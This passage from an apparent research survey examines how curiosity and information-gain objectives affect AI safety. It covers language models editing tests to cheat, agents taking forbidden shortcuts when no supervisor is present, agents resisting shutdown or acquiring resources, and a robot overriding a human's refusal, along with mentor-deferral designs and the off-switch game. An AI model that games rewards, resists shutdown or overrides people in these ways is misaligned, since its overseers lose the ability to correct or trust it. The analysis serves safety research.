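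Developers of language models are also adding exploration bonuses to the rewards used in training. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists methods that reward uncertainty in the model's choices, answers that differ in meaning from earlier ones, and unfamiliar chains of reasoning, as measured by random network distillation. Most of these methods measure novelty or entropy rather than information gain, but their use gives practical importance to the question of whether more exploration leads to more reward hacking.

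### Whether exploration finds more loopholes

An agent that tries more strategies is more likely to find a loophole. If one strategy in a thousand is a loophole, an agent that tries 100 strategies at random has about a 10 per cent chance of finding one, and an agent that tries 1,000 has about a 63 per cent chance. But exploration also turns up honest strategies, and the agent keeps whichever strategy earns the most reward. So exploration should reduce hacking when the best honest strategy earns more than any loophole, and increase it when a loophole earns more.

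*SAGE* (2025) describes an agent that seems to have explored too little. Its job was to rewrite search queries so that they found better results, but it got stuck copying the original query, which was a safe way to score fairly well. The researchers added a penalty for exact copies and a prompt that encouraged the agent to try alternatives. They call this "forced exploration" and say their tests confirm that it works, which makes sense because a better rewrite could earn more than a copy. However, the penalty only closes a loophole the researchers already knew about and doesn't reward the agent for learning anything.

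In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the obstacle to cheating seems to have been finding the loophole. Language models had to solve problems but could also edit the files that defined each problem and tested the solution. A three-billion-parameter model learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, and at its peak cheated about 60 per cent of the time. A seven-billion-parameter model needed a round of supervised fine-tuning first, but then reached about 96 per cent. An exploration bonus might have helped the larger model find the loophole without fine-tuning, though the experiment did not test one.

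Once the larger model had learned to cheat, making its choices more random reduced the cheating only modestly, from 96.3 per cent of the time when it always took its most probable next word to 85 per cent.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) contains the most direct test of exploration. It converts small grid worlds, designed to test the safety of reinforcement learning agents, into text for language models. Some of these worlds have both an observed reward, which the model sees and learns from, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designer wanted.

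One world comes close to a delusion box. The agent is supposed to water tomato plants, but it can use a bucket to make them all look watered. Without any training in this world, GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.26 and a hidden reward of 3.41. Two of the other three models also showed a gap, and the third scored 5.01 on both. I hesitate to call this cheating, because the prompts did not tell the models what they were supposed to do. In another world, telling a model its task raised its average hidden reward from −9 to 22.

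Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward in four of the worlds, not including the tomato world. In Boat Race, the designer wants the agent to complete laps but rewards it for crossing arrows in the right direction. The trained models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. The two largest reached an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0, against a maximum of about 50 for completing laps.

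In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut leads through a forbidden area, and the agent loses observed reward for taking it only if a supervisor is present. The trained models took the shortcut. The 14-billion-parameter model's observed reward rose to about 40 and its hidden reward to about 25, although that run stopped before training had fully settled.

Çağatan and Zhao blame a lack of exploration. They think the models are competent enough to find a rewarding strategy almost at once, and settle on it before discovering the safe one. So the researchers tried to make the models explore more in Absent Supervisor. One prompt asked the model to consider unexplored regions and question whether the obvious move was best. The model explored more at first, but settled on the shortcut as soon as it found it. Letting it see its last ten steps instead of two did not help.

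Çağatan and Zhao also tried an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for keeping its choice of words varied. A small bonus left the exploits in place, and one ten times larger made the models incoherent. They suggest that the models needed to commit to a different route for many steps, which varying individual words does not produce.

Their own numbers suggest another explanation, which is that the rewards gave the models little or no reason to behave as intended. In the earlier tests, an untrained model that completed laps in Boat Race earned an observed reward of about 24, compared with 22 for the trained models that went back and forth. If the episodes were equally long, a model that discovered laps would have had almost no incentive to switch to them. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut earns more than the safe route whenever the supervisor is away, so even a model that explored perfectly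 would still take it then.

None of these experiments rewarded a model for information gain. Nobody seems to have trained the same model with and without such a reward and then counted the loopholes each version found and used. For now, both the prediction that curiosity leads to more reward hacking and the hope that it leads to less rest on the general argument about search.

### Correcting the reward

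An agent that has learned about more than reward may adapt better when its designer corrects a mistake in the reward. Suppose the designer of the three-lever machine realises that she should have been rewarding the agent for saying which way the coin behind lever C lies. An agent with a high enough exchange rate for information will already have learned this by pulling C, whereas an agent that maximised the old reward never pulled C and has to guess or use up a pull to find out.

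The same should be true of larger models of the world. An agent that has learned only what the old reward made worthwhile will know little else, and the new reward may depend on what it missed. An agent that explored for information will have looked in more places. What it learned about how the world responds to its actions stays true when the reward changes, so it can use the same model to make new plans.

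In Hibbard's design, the agent first follows a training objective that makes it learn a model of its environment. It then switches to a "mature" goal, which the designer has described in terms of things the agent should be able to find in the model. In principle, a designer could replace the mature goal and keep the model. Hibbard does not test this, and there seems to be no experiment on whether agents that explored for information recover better from a corrected reward.

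The same knowledge can make the next mistake worse. A model that covers the whole environment also covers the part that calculates the reward, including its weaknesses. A reward maximiser studies that part only if it expects doing so to increase its reward. An agent with an information objective has a reason to study it anyway, so if the corrected reward still contains a loophole, the agent may already know where it is. This could be useful during development, when a curious agent in a closed test environment might reveal loopholes before they matter, but after deployment the designer would have to find them before the agent does.

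Changing the reward also does not change the information objective, so an agent that has been erasing and relearning the same fact can keep doing so.

The correction also has to reach the agent. If the agent has set a delusion box to show a reward of 1 at every step, it will still see a 1 after the designer changes the reward. Its model of the world may be excellent, and may even include the designer and her correction, but its reward gives it no reason to change its behavior.

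## Keeping exploration within bounds

A designer who can't be sure that either objective is right may still be able to control when the agent explores, how much it explores in total and who chooses the exploratory actions. This is hard with a pure reward maximiser, because it explores and seeks reward as part of a single plan. An agent that seeks information in a separate mode needs a rule for when to enter that mode, and the designer can write that rule.

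Theorists have designed several idealised agents of this kind and proved what happens to them in the long run. The results are encouraging about when and how much an agent explores, but very discouraging about letting it choose the exploratory actions.

### Bursts and expeditions

*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) describes an agent called BayesExp. It starts with a finite list of candidate environments that includes the true one. At each decision point, it checks how far each remaining candidate's predictions differ from its own overall prediction under each policy that might be best. If the largest difference exceeds a fixed threshold, BayesExp follows the policy that produces it for a fixed number of steps. Otherwise it maximises expected reward. It removes a candidate when that candidate's running total of disagreement gets too large.

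Every burst of exploration adds to some candidate's total, so the number of bursts is limited. With ten candidates, a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerated shortfall of 1 from a maximum value of 10, and a 10 per cent chance of failure, the limit is about 133,000 bursts of about 45 steps each. This is a worst-case limit, and BayesExp adapts when the environment is easier.

Jan Leike later revised the agent to use information gain. According to *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020), the new version explores whenever the information it expects from a burst of exploration exceeds a threshold that falls over time. During the burst, it behaves like the knowledge-seeking agent KL-KSA.

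The same three researchers had already replaced the threshold with a probability. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, present Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq considers "expeditions" of every length, where an $m$-step expedition is the plan that promises the most information over $m$ steps. At each step, its chance of taking the next action of an $m$-step expedition that began $k$ steps ago is

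$$\rho_{m,k} = \min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta\, V^{IG}_{m,k}\right\}$$

where $V^{IG}_{m,k}$ is the information gain that Inq expected from the expedition at its start, and $\eta$ is a constant that the designer sets. The first term stops the probabilities from adding up to more than 1 and makes long expeditions rare.

Inq never commits to finishing an expedition. It has to draw the same one again at every step, so its chance of completing a three-step expedition this way is at most $(1/36)^3$, or 1 in 46,656. An agent that committed to long expeditions would keep sacrificing large amounts of reward.

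Inq explores at random because earlier work had shown that no deterministic agent can learn to do as well as possible in every computable environment. A randomising agent can let its chance of exploring fall towards zero and still explore infinitely often, for example by exploring with probability $1/t$ at step $t$. The designer therefore controls how often Inq explores but can't know when it will. Peterson and Verstynen, by contrast, predicted that animals search deterministically.

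### Why exploration fades

Both agents explore less and less because an agent can't expect to learn more in total than the entropy of its initial beliefs. The proof is short. Let $w(\nu)$ be the probability that the agent first gives to environment $\nu$, and $w(\nu \mid h_n)$ the probability it gives after $n$ steps. Then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}[IG_t] = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\mathbb{E}_\nu\left[\log\frac{w(\nu\mid h_n)}{w(\nu)}\right] \le \sum_\nu w(\nu)\log\frac{1}{w(\nu)} = H(w)$$

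The first step works because, if the agent forgets nothing, each gain starts from the beliefs at which the previous one ended, so the intermediate terms cancel. The second step works because no probability exceeds 1. If Inq's probability of following some expedition kept returning to a fixed positive level, Inq would complete that expedition so often that its total information gain would exceed $H(w)$.

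The bound is useful only if the entropy $H(w)$ is finite, and with infinitely many hypotheses it may not be. Cohen and colleagues keep it finite through their choice of Inq's initial beliefs. They give each environment a probability that shrinks with the length of the shortest program that computes it, slightly faster than is usual.

Total information gain can grow without limit. Suppose a lever pays with an unknown probability, and the agent considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. The first pull is expected to provide about 0.28 bits of information. After a hundred pulls that paid half the time, the next is expected to provide about 0.007 bits. The expected gain per pull is roughly inversely proportional to the number of pulls so far, so the total keeps growing, by about 1.7 bits for each tenfold increase in pulls. An agent with a fixed threshold would still stop pulling,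 but the designer could not name a total that it would never exceed.

### An agent that must try everything

Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal, provided that it doesn't become more and more far-sighted over time. This means that in every computable environment, with probability 1, the value of its policy approaches the best value available from wherever it is. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent that destroys itself on the first step, and gets a reward of 0 forever after whatever it does, also meets this standard, because 0 is then the best value available.

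Cohen and colleagues (2020) prove that something like this is the usual outcome. If the environment satisfies their No Heaven condition, then for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is inaccessible if the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to bring it about with at least some fixed probability.

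One such event is the agent's own destruction. The agent will therefore be either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it can no longer reach a state in which it would be destroyed. The paper compares incapacitation to being in a psychiatric hospital where patients may not have pens. The proof holds for any definition of destruction because it covers every event that can be defined.

Suppose a strongly asymptotically optimal agent keeps coming back to the edge of a cliff. It has jumped nine times without harm, and it never jumps again. Now imagine a second environment that matches the real one until the tenth jump and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent never makes the tenth jump, so everything it sees fits both environments. In the second, it would be one jump away from the best possible future every time it reached the edge, but would never jump. Strong asymptotic optimality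 has to hold there too, because a program can compute that environment. So the agent has to jump a tenth time, and the same argument then applies to the eleventh.

The agent must therefore try every plan of this kind infinitely often. If each attempt has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving a thousand attempts is at most about 0.004 per cent, and its chance of surviving them all is zero. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, though it bothered him that he might be missing out.

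The No Heaven condition rules out real environments in which the agent can get nearly the maximum reward forever. Such an agent could safely ignore the cliff, since an imagined heaven would offer nothing better. The condition still allows the maximum reward to occur infinitely often, as long as it doesn't fill most of the future the agent cares about. A delusion box that shows a reward of 1 at every step would count as a heaven, so the general theorem doesn't cover environments that contain one. However, Cohen and colleagues note that the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time try everything whether or not there is a heaven.

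They prove a slightly weaker result for BayesExp, whose value approaches the best available only on average over time. For such agents, an event either happens or stops being accessible at regular intervals.

The information objective isn't the cause of any of this. The weaker result also applies to a Thompson sampling agent, which has no goal of gaining information. Here the agent samples whole environments from its beliefs instead of estimates for single levers. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues show in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* that the reward it loses per step shrinks to zero, but they have to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

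The requirement to do well in every computable environment dooms these agents. Cohen and colleagues overstate their result when they apply it to any agent that can't rule out a computable environment in advance. AIXI can't rule one out either, yet it may stop exploring, as they explain with an example. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, with an even chance that the date never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, and values scaled so that 1 means the maximum reward forever, trying action 1 at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, a later attempt is worth at most about 0.46, so the agent gives up. If the rewards start at step 500, it will never find out, but an agent that can stop exploring in this way can also stay away from the cliff.

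### Why the knowledge seeker's caution does not carry over

This seems to conflict with Orseau and colleagues' proof that KL-KSA avoids actions leading to inescapable traps. BayesExp and Inq explore as KL-KSA does, so one might expect them to avoid such actions too.

KL-KSA avoids traps because it would learn nothing inside one, and it has no incentive to use a delusion box for much the same reason. But it can avoid a trap for this reason only if it suspects that the trap exists and values what it would learn later. The other agents look less far ahead when they explore.

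Suppose a door has an even chance of leading to a trap, and going through it reveals whether it does, a gain of 1 bit. Everywhere else, the agent can gain 0.3 bits per step. On a one-step expedition, the agent goes through the door. On a ten-step expedition, going through the door first would gain 2.35 bits on average, because half the time the agent would be trapped and gain nothing more. Leaving the door until last would gain 3.7 bits, so the agent plans to do that. It still goes through on the tenth step, because information lost after that step doesn't count.

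A knowledge seeker that planned further ahead would wait longer before trying the door, but it too could lose its reason to wait once it had learned everything else. It is cautious so that it can keep gaining information, whereas the 2020 theorem concerns agents that must keep testing whether a risky action might bring more reward. The two results are compatible, and neither gives a designer much reason to let a curious agent choose its own experiments in a dangerous environment.

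### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that keeps the information-based timing but hands the exploratory actions to a mentor. When Mentee isn't deferring, it maximises expected reward according to its current beliefs. Its chance of deferring at a given step is

$$p_{\text{defer}} = \sum_{m}\sum_{k<m}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\min\left\{1,\; \frac{\eta}{m}V^{IG}_{m,k}\right\}$$

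This closely resembles Inq's rule, but $V^{IG}_{m,k}$ is now the expected information gain about both the environment and the mentor's policy from letting the mentor act for $m$ steps. Mentee therefore estimates how much it would learn from the mentor's likely actions, rather than searching for the most informative action, and defers more often when that estimate is higher.

Assuming again that Mentee does not become ever more far-sighted, Cohen and colleagues prove that its chance of deferring to the mentor falls to zero and that, in the long run, its policy is at least as valuable as the mentor's. An agent that always deferred would match the mentor too, but it would take up all of the mentor's time and could never do better. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, as long as the designer trusts them not to cause the disaster she fears.

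The second guarantee compares Mentee with the mentor from Mentee's current position. If Mentee entered a trap while pursuing reward, it would still satisfy the guarantee, because the mentor could do no better from there. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee explores safely but may still reach a destructive state by generalising badly when it exploits.

A simpler design would let the agent choose its own actions and have the mentor veto the dangerous ones. Cohen and colleagues agree that this would be better if the mentor could recognise every danger in time. They doubt that a mentor always could, since a person may avoid a complicated, unfamiliar course of action without being able to tell that it is dangerous. This is a good reason to let the mentor lead, but it also means that a lot could go wrong once Mentee stops asking, because it might then find such a course of action itself.

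They tested an approximate version in a ten-by-ten gridworld with walls, traps and reward dispensers. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 on 75 per cent of visits, and a trap gave −30 forever. Each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor. It deferred to the mentor on about 6.7 per cent of steps. The other learning agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee's one visible problem was that it was slow to return to a dispenser after the mentor led it away.

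Mentee outperformed its mentor, which is impressive because it shows that Mentee learned to use what the mentor showed it. Its advantage over the other agents is less impressive because only Mentee had help from someone who knew where the traps were. The experiment also didn't include an agent that consulted the same mentor on a fixed schedule or at random, so we can't tell from it how much the information-based timing contributed.

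### The same schedule inside a box

An earlier design hands over control for whole episodes. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who gives it rewards. A separate human mentor takes over an episode with probability $\min\{1, \eta\,IG\}$, where $IG$ is the information BoMAI expects to gain if the mentor does so.

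The guarantees resemble Mentee's. BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would, and it relies on the mentor less and less. Here the entropy bound gives a more explicit result:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i} p_i^2\right] \le \frac{\eta\,H(w)}{w(\mu)\,w(\pi^h)}$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that the mentor takes over episode $i$, $H(w)$ is the entropy of BoMAI's initial beliefs, and $w(\mu)$ and $w(\pi^h)$ are the probabilities that BoMAI first gave to the true environment and to the mentor's actual policy. If $\eta$ is 0.1 per bit, the entropy is 20 bits and the two probabilities multiply to one in a thousand, the right-hand side is 2,000. On average, the chance of a takeover would then be a half or more in at most 8,000 episodes.

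A designer can't use this bound to set a limit in advance, because calculating the right-hand side requires knowing the true environment. The bound is also on the squares of the probabilities, so it allows $p_i = 1/i$, under which the expected number of takeovers grows without limit, though very slowly. As a practical alternative, Cohen and colleagues suggest dismissing the mentor once BoMAI performs well enough and giving up the guarantee of further improvement.

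BoMAI's main safety property is that it has nothing to gain from affecting the world outside the room. The episode ends when the operator leaves the room, and by then BoMAI has already received all the reward it is trying to maximise. This argument depends on the room and the short episodes, and it applies only to episodes in which BoMAI pursues reward, because the mentor chooses the actions in the others.

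*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), the journal version, explains that BoMAI requests help with how to explore, while its expected information gain determines when it explores.

### Asking for help without curiosity

An agent can decide when to ask without measuring information. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that prepares for the worst. It collects world models, starting with the most probable, until they cover a set share of its beliefs, say 95 per cent, then chooses the policy whose worst result among those models is best.

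To decide whether to ask for help, the agent samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and calculates how much reward that mentor would get in that world. The mentor takes the next action if this reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove the same two things for this agent as for Mentee. It eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and its chance of asking falls to zero. They also prove something that Mentee lacks. Take any event that has never happened and that isn't too hard to compute from the agent's history. The probability that the agent never causes it for the first time, unless the mentor chose the action, is at least

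$$1 - \frac{1-b}{w(\mu_E)}$$

where $b$ is the share of its beliefs that the agent takes into account. The environment $\mu_E$ matches the real one until the event happens and pays nothing afterwards, and $w(\mu_E)$ is the probability that the agent first gave to it. This reverses the argument about the cliff. There, an imagined heaven forced the agent to jump, whereas here an imagined hell holds it back.

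The designer doesn't have to know which events to fear, but she has to set the agent's pessimism, $b$, very high. If $w(\mu_E)$ is one in a thousand, a 99 per cent guarantee requires $b$ to be at least 0.99999. The rule also covers good events, so the agent probably won't be the first to do something new and good either. It can still improve on its mentor in small ways. If heads gives twice as much reward as tails and the mentor picks between them with equal probability, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

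All of these designs take up the actual mentor's time. A less demanding method is to train a model of someone trustworthy and penalise the agent for straying from it. Developers of language models do something similar when they penalise a model for moving away from its original predictions during reinforcement learning. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows that this can't reliably control an advanced agent when the model of the trusted policy is a Bayesian predictor. In an unfamiliar situation, the predictor is uncertain about what a person would do and has to give many actions some probability, so the penalty for taking them may be small. Practical evidence is limited. The researchers fine-tuned a language model and found signs that the problem was relevant, but considered the systems of the time too weak to show the failure exactly as predicted.

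### How much the split contributes

| Agent | What prompts it to explore | Who chooses the exploratory actions | Bound to try everything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | No separate mode | The agent | Yes |
| BayesExp, revised | Expected information gain above a falling threshold | The agent | Yes |
| Inq | Chance, depending on expected information gain | The agent | Yes |
| Mentee | Chance, depending on expected information gain | The mentor | No |
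| BoMAI | The same, for whole episodes | The mentor | No |
| Pessimistic agent | The mentor might do much better than its own worst case | The mentor | No |

Most of the gain in safety comes from the mentor, since the last column changes with the third column rather than the second. Inq adds an information objective to Thompson sampling, but the agent is still bound to try everything. Mentee keeps nearly the same schedule as Inq but has the mentor do the exploring, which makes exploration as safe as the mentor.

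The separate information objective mainly helps limit the mentor's workload. The agent has less reason to ask for help as it learns, and the designer can adjust how often it asks through a constant, $\eta$. The simplest safe alternative is for the agent to defer to the mentor forever. But the pessimistic agent also asks less and less over time, so a separate information objective isn't the only way to limit the workload.

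Mentee can also waste the mentor's time. Suppose an agent already knows the reward from each of the machine's three levers, but not which way up the coin behind lever C is, and its mentor pulls levers at random. Mentee would continue to defer with some probability until the mentor happened to pull C, and would lose reward whenever the mentor pulled anything but the best lever. The pessimistic agent would never ask, because it already earns as much as any mentor could. Knowing which way up the coin is would be useful only if the designer later changed the reward to depend on it.

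In practice, an agent that asks whenever it has something to learn could need more or less of a mentor's limited time than one that asks only when reward is at stake. It might need less in total if early lessons prevent later mistakes. Testing this would require giving several agents the same mentor and varying only the rule for when to ask.

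## Shutdown, resources and deference to people

Off switches and rules about when to hand control to a mentor work only if the agent doesn't interfere. An agent that can plan ahead may work out that it would get more of what it values by keeping control. A separate information objective could give the agent a new reason to resist people or weaken a reason it already has to defer to them.

### Why a curious agent might resist shutdown

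In 2008 Omohundro argued, in *The Basic AI Drives*, that self-preservation is a likely subgoal for an AI system whatever its final goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the same point with the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, says that resources and power also help with most goals. According to Fourie, Turner and colleagues set out formal conditions under which seeking power is the best strategy, because an agent that keeps its options open can achieve more under many different objectives.

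Applied to an agent that seeks information, the argument has four premises:

1. The agent values what it will learn later, as well as what it can learn now.
2. It will learn more if it keeps running and has instruments, energy and access to places it hasn't seen.
3. People can take these things away.
4. The agent knows this and can stop them, at a lower cost than that of the information it would otherwise lose.

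The second premise is hard to deny, since an agent that has stopped running observes nothing. Designers want to keep the third true. That leaves the first and the fourth. An agent that plans only one step ahead doesn't satisfy the first, but it will also be bad at any investigation that takes preparation. Whether the fourth holds depends on how capable the agent is and how well people have protected the switch.

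Orseau and colleagues' proof that their knowledge-seeking agent avoids inescapable traps looks less reassuring when applied to shutdown. Permanent shutdown is such a trap, because the agent would learn nothing after it. If the agent's model of the world includes the off switch, the agent has the same reason to stop people from pressing it as it has to avoid a pit it can't escape.

### Whether the motive runs out

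One reply is that an agent's motive for staying on should shrink as it learns, because it can't expect to learn more than the entropy of its beliefs. If its uncertainty has fallen from 20 bits to 1, permanent shutdown would deprive it of at most one bit on average. By contrast, a reward maximiser that can earn 1 unit per step, with a discount factor of 0.99, always stands to lose 100 units of discounted reward.

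This difference may not change what the agent does. An agent that seeks only information compares one bit with none, so it will still resist shutdown if it loses no information by resisting. In an agent that maximises a weighted sum of information and reward, reward could outweigh the last bit. At an exchange rate of 0.5 units of reward per bit, the agent would accept shutdown if resisting reduced its reward by more than 0.5 units. But shutdown also ends the agent's reward, which gives it another motive to resist that the designer would have to remove separately.

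The motive is also strongest at the beginning, when the agent has the most to learn and its designers have had the least chance to find their mistakes.

A limit on the total also leaves the agent with a reason to learn faster. Suppose there are 20 bits to learn, one telescope yields a bit a year, and the agent discounts each year by a factor of 0.9. With one telescope, the 20 bits are worth about 8.8. With 20 telescopes, the agent could learn everything in the first year, for a value of 20. It has a strong reason to acquire the other 19 telescopes, even if someone else is using them.

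In some environments, an agent's motive to keep running doesn't fade. When an agent pulls a lever whose chance of giving a reward is unknown, the total information it gains keeps growing. If it doesn't discount the future, it loses about as much by stopping at 1,000 pulls instead of 10,000 as by stopping at 100 instead of 1,000. An agent that seeks surprise can keep getting it from random noise for as long as it has power.

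### Power as a goal in itself

In the instrumental argument, an agent seeks power because power helps it get something else. An agent could also have a measure of power as its objective. Empowerment is the most common such measure. It is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and their results:

$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(z)} I(z;s')$$

Here $z$ is a sequence of actions starting in state $s$, $s'$ is the state that results, and $p(z)$ is a way of choosing among the possible sequences. The mutual information between $z$ and $s'$ measures how much someone would learn about one by seeing the other.

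If an agent is in a room with four doors that each lead to a different room, it can produce four distinguishable results, and its empowerment over one step is 2 bits. If all four doors lead to the same cupboard, its empowerment is 0. It is also 0 if every door leads to a random room, because the agent's choice doesn't affect where it ends up. An agent that has been permanently switched off also has an empowerment of 0, so an empowerment maximiser has a direct reason to avoid shutdown.

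Empowerment, unlike information gain, doesn't run out as the agent learns, and this matters for safety. Once the agent knows where the four doors lead, it gains no information by going through them, but its empowerment is still 2 bits.

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that power-seeking can come directly from a drive of this kind. They build on Self-AIXI, an idealised agent that approximates Hutter's AIXI by predicting its own actions instead of searching through every possible future. Variational empowerment is an estimate of empowerment that is easier to calculate. Hayashi and Takahashi write it, in simplified notation, as

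$$\text{variational empowerment}= I(z;h') - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_i\,\|\,\zeta_i)\Big]$$

where $h'$ is the agent's later history, $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy and $\zeta$ is the policy that Self-AIXI currently predicts for itself. As the agent learns, $\zeta$ approaches $\pi^*$ and the last term falls to zero. They conclude that an agent which learns to act optimally also comes to maximise its empowerment.

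Hayashi and Takahashi claim in their abstract to prove that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI, but in the body of the paper they credit that result to earlier work. Their link with empowerment is a new interpretation of the last term, which they say has a weight of zero in the original version of Self-AIXI.

The interpretation also seems to show less than intended. When the last term reaches zero, variational empowerment equals $I(z;h')$, whatever its value. The estimate is then accurate, but the agent hasn't necessarily gained any control. If a cell contains only a single button that gives the maximum reward forever, and everywhere else gives less, the optimal policy is to walk into the cell and stay there. Self-AIXI could learn this policy perfectly and end up with no choices and an empowerment of 0.

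To rule out such cases, Hayashi and Takahashi need reward to be found in states where the agent has control. They say that maximising reward often requires the agent to seek out such states, which is plausible but is the instrumental argument again.

Hayashi and Takahashi's claim holds for an agent whose designer adds an empowerment bonus. If two regions offer equal reward, the agent will choose the one that gives it more control. This follows from the definition of empowerment and needs no experiment, and the paper reports none. But Hayashi and Takahashi treat empowerment and curiosity as nearly the same thing, and extend their warning to an AI scientist moved purely by intellectual curiosity. An agent that seeks information gain would prefer the region with more to learn, which could be the one where it has less control. It may still seek power as a means of learning more.

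### The off-switch game

The value of information can also give an agent a reason to accept shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that tries to maximise a human's utility but isn't sure what the human wants. The robot is considering an action with utility $U$, which the human knows but the robot doesn't. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait while the human either allows it or switches the robot off.

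Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, and the human always chooses what is best for her.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | +1 | 0 | 0.6 |

Waiting beats the next best choice by 0.4. In general, the advantage of waiting is

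$$\Delta=\min\big\{\mathbb{E}[U\mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\mathbb{E}[-U\mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\big\}$$

which here is the smaller of 0.6 and 0.4. It is never negative if the human is rational, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be good and could be bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information can't hurt. The 0.4 is also what Howard's formula gives for the value of learning whether the action is good.

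The result depends on the robot treating the human's decision as evidence. If lightning switched the robot off 40 per cent of the time, regardless of whether the action was good, waiting would be worth only $0.6\times0.2=0.12$, and the robot would do better to act at once.

Whether the robot defers also depends on how reliable the human is. Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability $\varepsilon$, and the robot thinks the action is good with probability $p$, which is above one half. Waiting is then worth $p-\varepsilon$ and acting is worth $2p-1$, so the robot waits only if $\varepsilon<1-p$, which means it thinks the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. At $p=0.6$ she can be wrong almost 40 per cent of the time, but at $p=0.99$ she has to be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think that a robot sometimes shouldn't defer, and give the example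 of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

A designer could try to keep $p$ low by making the robot less confident than the evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthens the incentive to defer but makes the robot less useful, and that this loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that an agent can value information without deferring to people. His example is Rob, an AI assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and letting a perfectly reliable Alice decide is worth 40.5. If the chance that her answer is misleading is more than about 1.2 per cent, Rob does better by booking than by letting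 her decide. At 2 per cent, Rob loses nothing by listening to her, but it will book the hotel whatever she says.

### How a separate information objective can displace deference

In the off-switch game, information has value only because it leads to better choices for the human. A robot could instead have a separate information objective and a switching rule that gives control to whichever policy has the higher expected score. If deferring has an expected score of 0.6 and an intrusive experiment, such as opening a patient's sealed medical file, is expected to yield 0.7 bits of information, the information-seeking policy takes over. This happens even if the human objects strongly, because her objection doesn't change how much information the file contains.

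Other ways of combining the objectives give different results. Suppose the experiment harms the human by 1 unit. Assume for now that nothing the robot learns from her decision counts as information.

| Rule | Information the experiment must offer to displace deference |
|---|---|
| Larger of the two | More than 0.6 bits, however great the harm |
| Weighted sum with $\lambda=1$ | More than 1.6 bits |
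| Reward first, information to break ties | No amount is enough |
| Most information, with at least 0.3 reward | No amount is enough |
| Information first, reward to break ties | Any amount |

The risk therefore comes mostly from rules that let an agent ignore harm. A weighted sum at least counts harm, but a large enough discovery can still outweigh it.

If the human's answer also counts as information, the robot looks more cooperative because it has more reason to ask her, but the information objective still gives it no reason to obey her. A 60–40 question has an entropy of about 0.97 bits, so under the larger-of-two rule the robot would prefer the medical file to asking her only if the file offered more than that. The robot gets this information by hearing the answer. Once she has said no, the information objective may give it a reason to go ahead and see what happens.

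An information objective does help when an agent would otherwise avoid information. Neth notes that agents can rationally refuse free information if they are especially averse to risk or unsure that they will update their beliefs correctly. He thinks advanced agents will often be unsure in this way, because exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable and any physical system can malfunction. Such an agent might avoid finding out what people want. A separate reward for learning would give it a reason to ask, but again not a reason to obey.

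A separate information-seeking objective could also make the agent ask too much. Suppose a robot is certain that an action is good but doesn't know which of eight equally likely reasons the human has for wanting it. The answer would give the robot 3 bits of information but can't change what it does. A robot that maximizes only the human's reward would never ask. One that also counts each bit as 0.1 units of reward would interrupt her even if this reduced her reward by as much as 0.3.

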